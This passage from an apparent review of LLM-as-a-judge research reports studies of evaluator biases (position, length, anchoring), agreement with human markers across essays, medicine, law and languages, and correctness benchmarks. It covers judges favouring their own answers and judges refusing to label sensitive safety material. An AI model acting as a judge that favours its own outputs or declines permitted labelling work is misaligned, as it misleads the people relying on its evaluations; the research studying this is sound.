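| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
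| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 0.916 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

Only Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash have both repeat reliability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency–bias paradox. These two judges are also the most repeatable on MT-Bench.

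The published position biases look too large for their definition. If a judge never calls a tie, each flipped pair can add at most one extra win to a slot, so the bias can't exceed half the flip rate. But Qwen 3 8B's bias is slightly larger than its flip rate. For four of these judges, the bias and the flip rate are nearly equal, which suggests that the reported bias is the difference between the two slots' shares. In that case, Qwen 3 8B picks its favoured slot about 60% of the time, not 69%, and the ranking of the judges would stay the same.

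A low average position bias can also hide a strong effect of order. MiniMax M2.7 has a bias of only 0.020, yet it changes 18.1% of its verdicts when the answers are swapped. Its repeat reliability implies that perhaps 6% or 7% of verdicts would change on a repeat with the same order, so random variation explains less than half of those changes. For the rest, the model seems to favour the first answer on some questions and the second on others, and these preferences cancel out in the average.

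The order of the answers seems to matter most when a judge cannot identify the correct one. GPT-4o-mini, which does poorly on JudgeBench, flipped its verdicts three times as often there as on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flipped less often there than on MT-Bench.

### Length and other surface features

Most of the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 wrongly favored answers with padded lists, but Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers in 2026. The correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges. A correlation of that size explains about 0.01% of the variation in verdicts, compared with the 20–40% that they quote from 2023-era work.

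These correlations are surprisingly low, even for judges that ignore length. As the previous section described, predictors that see only length, formatting and similar cues can reproduce 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, so a judge that agrees with more than 80% of those votes should show some correlation with length. The correlations may be low because the audit shows every pair in both orders. If the calculation reverses the verdicts but not the length differences, the two orders cancel out and every judge's correlation falls close to zero.

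An experiment that changes an answer's length is more informative than a correlation. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such a test, JudgeBiasBench, for length and 11 other biases. They distinguish bias from plain error, such as missing a false claim. A judge shows bias if it prefers the false claim once a citation to an invented textbook is added.

They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. For most of the biases, a language model rewrote the pair so that the worse answer gained the tempting feature (extra length, a citation, bold headings, a confident tone) and the better answer lost it. A second model removed pairs in which the edit seemed to have changed which answer was better. For other biases the researchers swapped the order, or told the judge that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. The bias sensitivity rate is:

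(verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it) / (verdicts that were right before the change)

The table gives this rate for six of the 18 judges, followed by the number of verdicts that changed in each direction across all 12 biases, out of 4,504 pairs.

| Judge | Length | Position | All 12 biases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J 13B | 73.8% | 15.5% | 38.5% | 1,149 | 201 |
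| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2% | 45.8% | 22.2% | 766 | 303 |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 9.1% | 12.3% | 476 | 273 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 7.9% | 11.8% | 444 | 222 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 9.6% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 |

The full results include 15 rates above 50%. Thirteen are for GPT-3.5 and three small models fine-tuned for judging (Auto-J, JudgeLM and Prometheus), and two are for reward models, which output only a score. No general-purpose model newer than GPT-3.5 has a rate above 50% for any of the biases.

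Even the lower rates probably overstate the bias of strong judges. Zhou and colleagues did not rerun the judges on unedited pairs, so verdicts that would have changed anyway count as bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts but gained 291, a net loss of about two points of accuracy. GPT-3.5 lost more than 21 points. But the net figure may understate the bias, because the filtering step kept pairs that another strong model still judged correctly after the edit.

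Both studies tested Qwen3 8B. Norman and colleagues report a length correlation of 0.0011 for it, while Zhou and colleagues found that lengthening the worse answer overturned 41.2% of its correct verdicts. So a near-zero correlation in the audit is no evidence that padding won't change a judge's verdicts. Padding affected the strongest judges of 2025 much less than GPT-3.5, but it still affected them, and the JudgeBiasBench results include none of the frontier models of 2026.

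### Self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models better at recognizing their own news summaries also preferred them more strongly. Such findings don't necessarily show bias, since a good model may choose its own text because that text is better.

One solution is to compare the judge with other judges. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) subtracted the win rate that a panel of three other models gave a judge's answers from the win rate the judge gave them itself. Qwen2.5 72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, while the panel gave it 54.5%. By this measure it slightly underrated itself, although its own figure alone would suggest mild self-preference. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74% of a sample of 100.

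The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, gave itself a win rate 41.7 points above the panel's figure, while the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded the panel's figure by only 2.1. A small model could show a large gap without favouring itself. If its answers deserve to win 5% of the time, but it can't tell good answers from bad and picks at random, it will give itself a 50% win rate. Subtracting the 5% it deserves then gives an apparent self-preference of 45 points.

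Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for measuring self-preference. They measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own answer on questions where that answer was wrong or inferior. Then they replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

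The control removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference when applied to 37,448 comparisons from the set-ups of four earlier studies. In the news-summary set-up of Panickssery and colleagues, the effect reversed. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles 49.2% of the time, but it was 17.8 percentage points more likely to choose another model's inferior summary. Some real self-preference remained elsewhere. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points. Nearly all these judges date from 2024 or earlier.

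Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as about equal. Each pair was shown in both orders. They measured self-preference as how often a judge picked its own answer in both orders, minus how often it picked a designated answer in both orders when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest self-preference, at 30.7 percentage points (74.1% against a baseline of 43.4%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −22.9 points (19.3% against 42.2%). Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three were close to zero.

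A judge can score near zero without being fair. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001, but it almost never picked the same answer in both orders, whoever had written it. The subtraction also can't fully remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The baseline includes each pair of outside answers both ways round, so it only measures how often the judge's verdict stays the same. A judge that likes numbered lists and also writes them would still appear to favour itself.

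Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested self-preference with writing style removed. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, then rated their own and one another's choices on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten rated their own choices higher on average than the others'. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its choices among the best. After excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same marks, and adjusting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

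The researchers then labeled the choices, sometimes falsely. The same choices scored about 0.4 points higher when labeled "your own selection" than when labeled "another language model", regardless of their real source. All ten judges favored the "your own selection" label. Because the models rated lists and not prose, the experiment can't rule out that models prefer their own writing, but it shows that evaluators should keep authorship out of the prompt.

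### Scores left in the prompt

Some systems send an answer back for revision until a judge accepts it, and the judge's prompt may still include its earlier score when it grades the next version. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether including an earlier score affects the new one. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The prompt contained either no history, a note that the text was a revision, or that note plus an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew the previous score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text.

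Seven models gave lower scores with the full set of details than with no history, by more than the uncertainty in the estimates. Scores fell by 0.71 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 with GPT-4.1, while those from Llama 3.1 8B barely changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1.

Only some of these results fit the usual sense of anchoring, in which a judgment moves towards a number the judge has just seen. On a summarization task, GPT-4.1's scores rose with the earlier score. On one creative-writing task, however, its average score fell from 5.0 without history to about 4.4 with the full details. The first digit usually changed from 5 to 4, and it hardly mattered whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. This looks more like a reaction to the information that the text had already failed. Such a reaction is reasonable, since nothing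 showed the judge that the earlier score was random, but it defeats the purpose of asking for an independent grade.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 commercial messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it couldn't see the old label, and only 11.3% when it could. Among the other messages, GPT-4.1 judged 167 correctly without seeing a label. When shown a wrong label for those 167, it changed 17 verdicts (10.2%) to match.

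An instruction to ignore the history prevented any net loss of accuracy on the messages that the older classifier had labelled correctly. On the mislabelled ones, GPT-4.1 still corrected fewer errors when it could see the old label (22.5%, against 29.7% when it couldn't). The instruction also didn't help on a summarization task, where asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Deleting the old score is safer where the workflow allows it. Showing the judge a score for something else can still be useful. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes adding a scored answer to a different question, so that the judge has a fixed point for its scale.

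### What swapping, repeating and panels repair

Norman and colleagues turn their results into a five-step check to carry out before using a judge:

1. Report agreement corrected for chance, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the system can't return a stored verdict.
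4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If repeat reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The check would catch a judge like Qwen 3 8B, but it doesn't test for self-preference or anchoring. Norman and colleagues also advise against giving length much attention under standard pairwise prompts, which is hard to accept given the JudgeBiasBench results. Norman and colleagues' figures come from one pairwise prompt with little or no reasoning, so a developer who uses another prompt, a higher temperature or a judge that reasons first should repeat the measurements in that setting.

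Judging each pair in both orders cancels out a bias toward the first slot on average, because each answer gets that advantage once. But if the judge picks the same slot both times, its verdicts show no preference between the answers, and the result should be counted as a tie. Swapping the order does not correct for biases related to length, authorship or old scores, because these stay with the answers or the prompt when the order changes.

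Averaging repeated judgments reduces random error but not systematic bias. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent runs, so averaging four runs halves it. The narrower margin of error can make a biased score look more trustworthy.

A panel of different judges can reduce biases that its members don't share. Self-preference is a good candidate, because only one member can be the author of a given answer, and the models that Yang and colleagues tested differed even in the direction of the effect. Shared errors limit what a panel can do. If each judge's errors have variance V, and the errors of any two judges have correlation c, the average of m judges has an error variance of:

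V × (c + (1 − c) / m)

If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, using five judges reduces the variance by 40%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 50%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* therefore measures this correlation as well as the gain from using a jury. Its eight judges come from only two model families, Qwen3 and MiniMax, and judges from the same family are likely to make the same mistakes because they share much of their training.

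Averaging the scores of several judges doesn't reduce a bias they all share. The eight models in the anchoring experiment came from six developers, yet none gave higher scores on average after seeing the history. A panel that averaged their scores would still have marked the texts down by about a quarter of a point.

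## Judging quality: conversation, summaries, essays and expert work

In most of the bias tests above, judges chose between two chatbot answers. Developers, teachers and hospitals also want judges to grade summaries, essays and medical advice, where quality is a matter of degree and a profession often sets the standard. Judges' performance varies widely with the task.

### Twenty datasets and eleven older models

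*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) presents the broadest comparison, JUDGE-BENCH, which combines 20 existing datasets with human labels. (It is unrelated to JudgeBench, the set of correctness labels described earlier.) The researchers gave 11 models the annotators' original instructions where possible and compared the models' judgments with the human labels on more than 70,000 items. They measured agreement with κ for categories and Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, for graded scores. ρ is 1 when two graders put the items in the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order reverses the other.

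The models all date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o averaged a κ of 0.28 and a ρ of 0.50, and no other model had a higher average on either measure. The individual results behind these averages are very uneven. The last column of the table gives the agreement between a single human rater and the pooled human label, where the data allow it.

| Task | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instruction (LLMBar) | κ 0.84 | – |
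| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | κ 0.72 | κ 0.74 |
| Quality of generated recipes | ρ 0.78 | ρ 0.65 |
| Quality of news summaries (NewsRoom) | ρ 0.59 | ρ 0.62 |
| Plausibility of a line in a phone call (Switchboard) | ρ 0.66 | ρ 0.80 |
| Quality of chatbot replies (Topical Chat) | ρ 0.26 | ρ 0.56 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | κ −0.24 | κ 0.27 |

Every model did poorly at judging how engaging a text was, and no model was consistently the best. On the SummEval summaries, the open model Mixtral 8x22B reached a ρ of 0.54, while GPT-4o reached 0.35.

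Bavaresco and colleagues also found that judges agreed more with non-experts than with experts, and more on text written by people than by machines. Both comparisons are mostly between different datasets, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. On DICES-350, which has labels from experts and from crowdworkers, GPT-4o's κ was about equally bad against both (−0.20 and −0.22).

A measure that agrees only weakly with people on single items can still be useful for comparing whole systems, because its errors partly cancel over many items. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of conversational systems in which automatic measures ranked the systems perfectly, although their agreement with people on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. Such a measure might be acceptable for choosing between two chatbots, but it shouldn't be used to mark an individual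 student's work.

### Newer judges on subjective ratings

The closest thing to a replication with 2026 models covers a much narrower field, software engineering. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of human ratings, covering 1,163 code summaries, 400 messages describing code changes, and the readability of 124 code snippets. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the best judges in the original studies, which were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large.

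That fits the results on MT-Bench, where agreement with human preferences barely changed across two generations of OpenAI models. One reason is that the raters often disagreed with each other. When six raters scored how well each message captured the change, they all gave the same score for only 8.5% of the messages. Agreement among the nine raters of readability was also low, with an alpha of 0.23.

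He and colleagues compared each human rater with the median of the other raters, and by that standard people still did better than the best original judges on all three sets. On the items that divided the raters most, some judges seemed to beat people, but much of this apparent advantage comes from how the items are chosen. Picking items because the raters disagree guarantees low agreement among those raters, while scores from outside the panel, including the judge's, play no part in the choice. When the researchers put a held-out human in the judge's place on the code summaries, that person also seemed to beat the panel.

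### Physics answers, essays and plots

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested language-model judges on different kinds of physics work. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 marked four sets of work that people had already marked, and the researchers averaged the models' marks into a committee mark.

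- **Exam questions:** 771 answers to Durham University exam questions. The judges marked them blind, meaning without a solution, and the people who had set the questions supplied the human marks.
- **School and textbook questions:** 1,151 answers, each with three human markers. The judges marked them blind, with the correct solution, or with a false solution that had, for example, the wrong sign or an error by a factor of ten.
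- **Essays:** 55 scripts of five short essays each, with five human markers. The judges marked them blind, with the marking guidance, or with the guidance and five example scripts that showed the marks people had given (the anchored condition).
- **Plots:** 1,400 graphs from 100 submissions to a laboratory course, with three human markers. Only the three judges that accept images took part, and they also saw the notebook leading up to each graph.

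The answers to the exam, school and textbook questions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because student scripts weren't available. The table gives the committee's results, except for the plots, where it gives the range across the three judges.

| Work | Condition | Average error, % of available marks | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Blind | 21.6 | 0.70 |
| School and textbook questions | Blind | 12.7 | 0.85 |
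| | Correct solution | 8.3 | 0.89 |
| | False solution | 31.6 | 0.77 |
| Essays | Blind | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| | Guidance | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| | Guidance and examples | 3.2 | 0.03 |
| Plots | 0–5 scale | 6 to 10 | 0.84 to 0.91 |

A correct solution helped the judges mainly to catch wrong answers that looked right. Without it, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero, typically a plausible number with sensible units. With it, they did so for only two. But the number of answers that deserved full marks and got zero from all five judges rose from nine to 12. One answer that all five judges failed gave a difference of 9.361 yards where the key had 9.4. A false solution more than doubled the committee's error, although the judges still put the answers in roughly the right order.

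A judge can match the average human mark for a set of essays and still fail to rank them correctly. Marking blind, the judges averaged 52 out of 100, while people averaged 66. Five marked examples raised the judges' average to 64 and cut the committee's error to 3.2 marks, less than half the 6.8 marks by which two human markers typically differed. But the rank correlation with human marks stayed at zero. Yeadon and colleagues give the example of a marker who should give five essays 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 but gives those marks in reverse order, so that the average and spread are correct but the best essay gets the lowest mark.

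The anchored judges kept their marks close to the middle, which works very well because human marks on these essays are tightly bunched. Based on the published spread and reliability of the human marks, a marker who gave every script 66 without reading it would miss the five-marker average by only about 2.3 marks, a smaller error than the committee's.

The judges may still be able to tell a good physics essay from a bad one. Pairs of human markers barely agreed on how to rank the scripts, with an average correlation of 0.05. With marks that noisy, even a judge that scored every script's true quality perfectly would probably correlate with the five-marker average at only about 0.4, and 55 scripts are too few to measure such a correlation well. The plots were also easier to rank because their quality varied far more, with student submissions averaging 64 out of 70 and AI-generated ones 41.

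Disagreement among the judges helped identify the committee's errors on the school and textbook questions. The 20% of answers on which the blind judges differed most accounted for 59% of the committee's total error, so sending those answers to a person would leave the rest with about half the original average error. Selecting answers by disagreement worked no better than selecting at random on the plots, and worse than that on the essays.

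### Essays that people can rank

School essays make a fairer test, because their markers agree much better. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 essays by American students aged roughly 11 to 16, using the official 1–6 rubric. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a form of κ for ordered scales:

QWK = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

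The agreement score weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Human markers score 0.745 against each other on these essays, and 0.70 is a common minimum for operational use. The open models scored between 0.27 and 0.60. On the first 50 essays, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.734, which would put them level with people. But with so few essays, the true value for Fable 5.1 could be from about 0.59 to 0.85.

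All 18 open models used a narrower range of scores than people did. On average, they gave 4.0 to essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1. The models also gave length less weight. The rank correlation between score and word count was 0.73 for people and 0.42 for the typical model. This is the opposite of the preference for padding found in chatbot comparisons.

Rangel and Davalos then used 100 human-scored essays to learn where each grade should begin. Calibrated this way, the average of the three best models reached a QWK of 0.62, and a formula that only counted words reached 0.69. Combining the two gave 0.76. So the models' scores captured something about quality that length misses, but they needed calibration to reflect how these markers used the scale. Agreement with the markers doesn't show whether they were right to give length so much weight.

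Results for university coursework are similar. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. When two assignments were ten points apart in the human marks, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 points apart on average. The models marked first-class work about 12 points lower than the human markers did, and marked work below 50 higher by about the same amount.

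Some squeezing of marks is sensible, because a judge that can't predict the human mark well makes smaller errors by staying near the middle. When Corsi and colleagues stretched Claude's marks to match the human spread, its QWK rose from 0.46 to 0.49, but its average error rose from 6.7 points to 7.6. Averaging the three models' marks didn't help, because the models mostly over-marked and under-marked the same assignments. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 even after allowing for the human mark. The best QWK for any model or combination was 0.62 at Cambridge and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, so good agreement with human markers at one university is weak evidence of good agreement at another.

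### Medicine and law

Expert graders are expensive, so there is a strong reason to replace them with model judges but often little evidence of how well those judges perform. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports median agreement of 83% between judges and experts across 13 studies. In one study it covers, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

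*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 as judges of answers that physicians had already scored, drawn from five sets of clinical cases. The judges received the published rubrics. On three sets, the best judge agreed with physicians at least as often as two physicians agreed with each other. On the other two, it agreed less often (87% against 92%, and 84% against 95%). The best judge varied by set. On a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with the physicians 68% of the time, about as often as the physicians agreed with each other, while Claude and GPT-5 agreed with them 28% to 30% of the time.

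The judges weren't consistently harsh or lenient, so no fixed correction would make their scores reliable. Claude scored 17 points below the physicians on one set and four points above them on another. Training on local examples helped. When Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, on 93 scored answers from two of the diagnostic cases, its agreement rose from 46% to 61%. Putting five scored examples in the prompt was less dependable, and on one set it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%.

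Ranking whole systems is also difficult when they are close in quality. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from four AI systems to questions in their own specialties. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the same pairs. Like the physicians, the judges generally ranked OpenEvidence first, but their rankings of the other systems differed from the physicians'. OpenEvidence's maker also ran the surveys. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude, −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers, and −0.07 for a panel of the judges. These figures are rough, because swapping two neighbouring systems in a ranking of four changes τ by 0.33, and the physicians often disagreed with each other (κ of 0.09 to 0.38).

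In law, *BenGER* (2026) compared a judge with blind human reviewers on solutions to German legal problems. The rank correlation was 0.76 on 30 solutions by people and 0.49 on 15 by language models. The gap matches the one in JUDGE-BENCH, but 15 solutions are too few to confirm it. *Magis-Bench* (2026) reports that four judges ranked models almost identically on tasks set for magistrates, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.984 out of 1. That coefficient measures only agreement among judges, who can agree closely on wrong marks, as the psychology assignments show.

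### Harmful outputs

Safety labels produced some of the worst results in JUDGE-BENCH. GPT-4o had a κ of 0.01 on the safety of medical answers and about −0.2 on the three sets of DICES labels, though it reached 0.49 on ToxicChat, which labels toxic messages in conversations with chatbots.

Refusals explain part of this. Many models declined to label sensitive material or gave an explanation instead of a label, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each invalid response with a random label. Random labels pull κ towards zero but can't push it consistently below zero, so on DICES the judges' own labels must have disagreed with people's more often than chance would predict. People also disagree with each other about these conversations, with a κ of around 0.3 between one rater and the pooled label. A developer who uses a judge as a safety filter should therefore count refusals separately and find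 out whose idea of harm the labels reflect.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested judges in 23 languages and found that they score more leniently in languages with less training data. On its safety questions, with the same pass mark for every language, the share of answers that passed differed between languages by 20 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini and 33 for Qwen3-32B, neither of which is a leading model of 2026. Hindi and Hebrew were among the most leniently scored languages, and English was among the most strictly scored. A filter tuned in English could therefore let more answers through in Hindi.

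### Other languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether a judge gives the same verdict when only the language changes. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, graded parallel versions of the same answers in five tasks covering 25 languages. Agreement between languages averaged a Fleiss's kappa of about 0.3, and agreement with English verdicts was weakest for languages such as Telugu. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, nor was a model trained specially for many languages.

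That kappa understates how consistent the judges were. Every answer in the test was correct, so a good judge accepts nearly all of them, and chance agreement is very high. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to one set of reading questions and had a kappa of 0.14, which implies that any two language versions got the same verdict about 96% of the time. GPT-4o accepted 85% of the answers to maths questions and had a kappa of 0.24, which implies about 80% agreement, a more serious inconsistency. Because the test included no wrong answers, it also can't show whether judges are too lenient in some languages.

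A later study, *When Languages Disagree* (2026), shows that a judge can be consistent across languages without being accurate. The basic judge was most consistent on a set of hard exam questions, with a kappa of 0.55, but was only 56% accurate there. On a set of story endings, it was 74% accurate with a kappa of 0.24. Many evaluators check neither consistency nor accuracy. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found only 33 papers in a large language-processing archive that used judges in multilingual settings. Most relied on a single judge, and many lacked direct checks by speakers of the less-resourced languages.

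### Do explicit criteria explain the pattern?

Yeadon and colleagues suggest that judges do well when the criteria are explicit and refer to things a marker can see in the work, such as a labelled axis or a correct final value. Much of the evidence fits this view. GPT-4o was nearly as good as a person at checking a summary against its source, but poor at judging whether a text was engaging. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting facts from records, and 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety.

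But people also agree with each other more on the structured tasks. In the medical review, physicians scored only 0.57 to 0.73 against each other on the complex tasks, so the same disagreement may have limited the judges' scores. JUDGE-BENCH allows a partial check because it includes a deductive reasoning set on which the human labels agreed perfectly. GPT-4o's κ on that set was 0.42 and Gemini 1.5's was 0.22, so at least in 2024, agreement among people wasn't always enough for a judge to match them.

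Written criteria don't guarantee that a model will grade as human experts do, either. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts per model on the psychology assignments. Adding the university's full rubric made no difference to GPT or Claude and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points. Marking guidance didn't improve the ranking of the physics essays. Gemini applied the 19-point medical rubric much as the physicians did, but Claude and GPT-5 didn't, though they had the same rubric. A phrase like "clear argument" is precise only to a reader who already knows how clear the argument has to be, which may be why scored examples often help a model use the scale when a longer rubric doesn't.

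More specific rubrics have a better record. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study in which rubrics written for each question beat general ones. *Beyond the Individual* (2026), in which physicians and a judge scored clinical notes on the same detailed dimensions, reports rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.87 between them on one of its datasets. Splitting a grade into yes/no items also makes it harder for a judge to bunch its scores in a narrow part of the scale, and it shows where the judge fails. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria, which a single overall score would have hidden. Fu and Liu found yes/no verdicts more consistent across languages than grades from 1 to 5, though this may be because there are fewer options.

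A rubric's omissions can matter more than how consistently a judge applies it. Feng, Patel and colleagues object that using a fixed rubric means assuming in advance what makes an answer good, and they prefer to have specialists compare answers directly. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening of each diagnostic case and had their fine-tuned judge score the answers. Within the first 50 tokens, roughly 40 words, GPT-5 had earned at least 80% of the rubric's points on all four cases. The researchers suspect that such rubrics give credit for good guesses, and a judge that copied the physicians' scoring perfectly would give the same credit.

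## Judging correctness: mathematics, science and settled facts

Researchers can check a judge's verdict on a calculation or a theorem against the truth, rather than against people's opinions, which can reasonably differ on something like the quality of an essay. If the correct answer also doesn't change over time, outdated training data can't explain the judge's mistakes. The main question is then whether a judge can grade an answer to a question that it couldn't answer itself.

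### When checking is easier than solving

Checking an answer often takes less work than finding one. Someone looking for the prime factors of 8,633 by hand might try 23 primes before reaching 89, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. A finished sudoku or a proposed solution to an equation is also easy to check. In such cases, a judge could reliably grade answers that it had little chance of producing.

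The advantage disappears when an answer doesn't contain the evidence for it. If a question asks for the melting point of copper and the answer is 1,085 °C, a judge without documents has to know the melting point already. Otherwise it can reject −400 °C, which is below absolute zero, but it can't detect a plausible wrong number. A statistic computed from hundreds of measurements is even harder to check, because the judge needs the measurements and has to repeat the calculation. Long proofs fall in between, because every step is on the page but the error may be a case the proof never considers, which the judge has to notice.

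### JudgeBench from 2024 to 2026

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, started from the opposite intuition. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They used this idea to build difficult pairs:

1. Take a hard question that has a known answer and an automatic way of checking responses.
2. Have GPT-4o answer it several times, and check each response.
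3. Drop the question if the responses are all right or all wrong.
4. Have a second model check the responses too, and drop any on which it disagrees with the automatic check. This removes responses that failed only because of their formatting.
5. Pair a right response with a wrong one.

The resulting set has 350 pairs: 154 on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, so a judge can infer little from style about which one is correct.

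Judges saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that told it to answer the question first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%. A judge that tossed a coin each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, so Tan and colleagues are a little harsh in describing GPT-4o's scores as barely better than guessing. Models that reason at length before answering did much better, with 75.4% for o1-preview and 80.9% for o3-mini, a model from early 2025.

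By spring 2026, the best judges had nearly solved the benchmark. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right response 95.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.4%, apparently excluding ties. The judges' kappas suggest that counting ties as errors would lower these figures to between 92% and 94%. The scoring was also easier than in the original study, because each judge gave only one verdict per pair. GPT-4o was tested in both studies and scored 66.7% in the audit, so the change of method and prompt perhaps raised its score by 10 to 16 points. The gap of almost 30 points between GPT-4o and the best judges in the audit reflects improvement in the models.

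Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the questions behind the pairs. The table compares their scores as solvers and as judges.

| Model | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging | All: solving | All: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% | 64.6% | 64.3% |
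| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% | 40.3% | 47.1% |

(The original prints 63.3% for Llama's maths solving. No whole number of correct answers out of 56 gives that figure, but 62 out of the 98 reasoning questions does, so two columns have probably changed places.)

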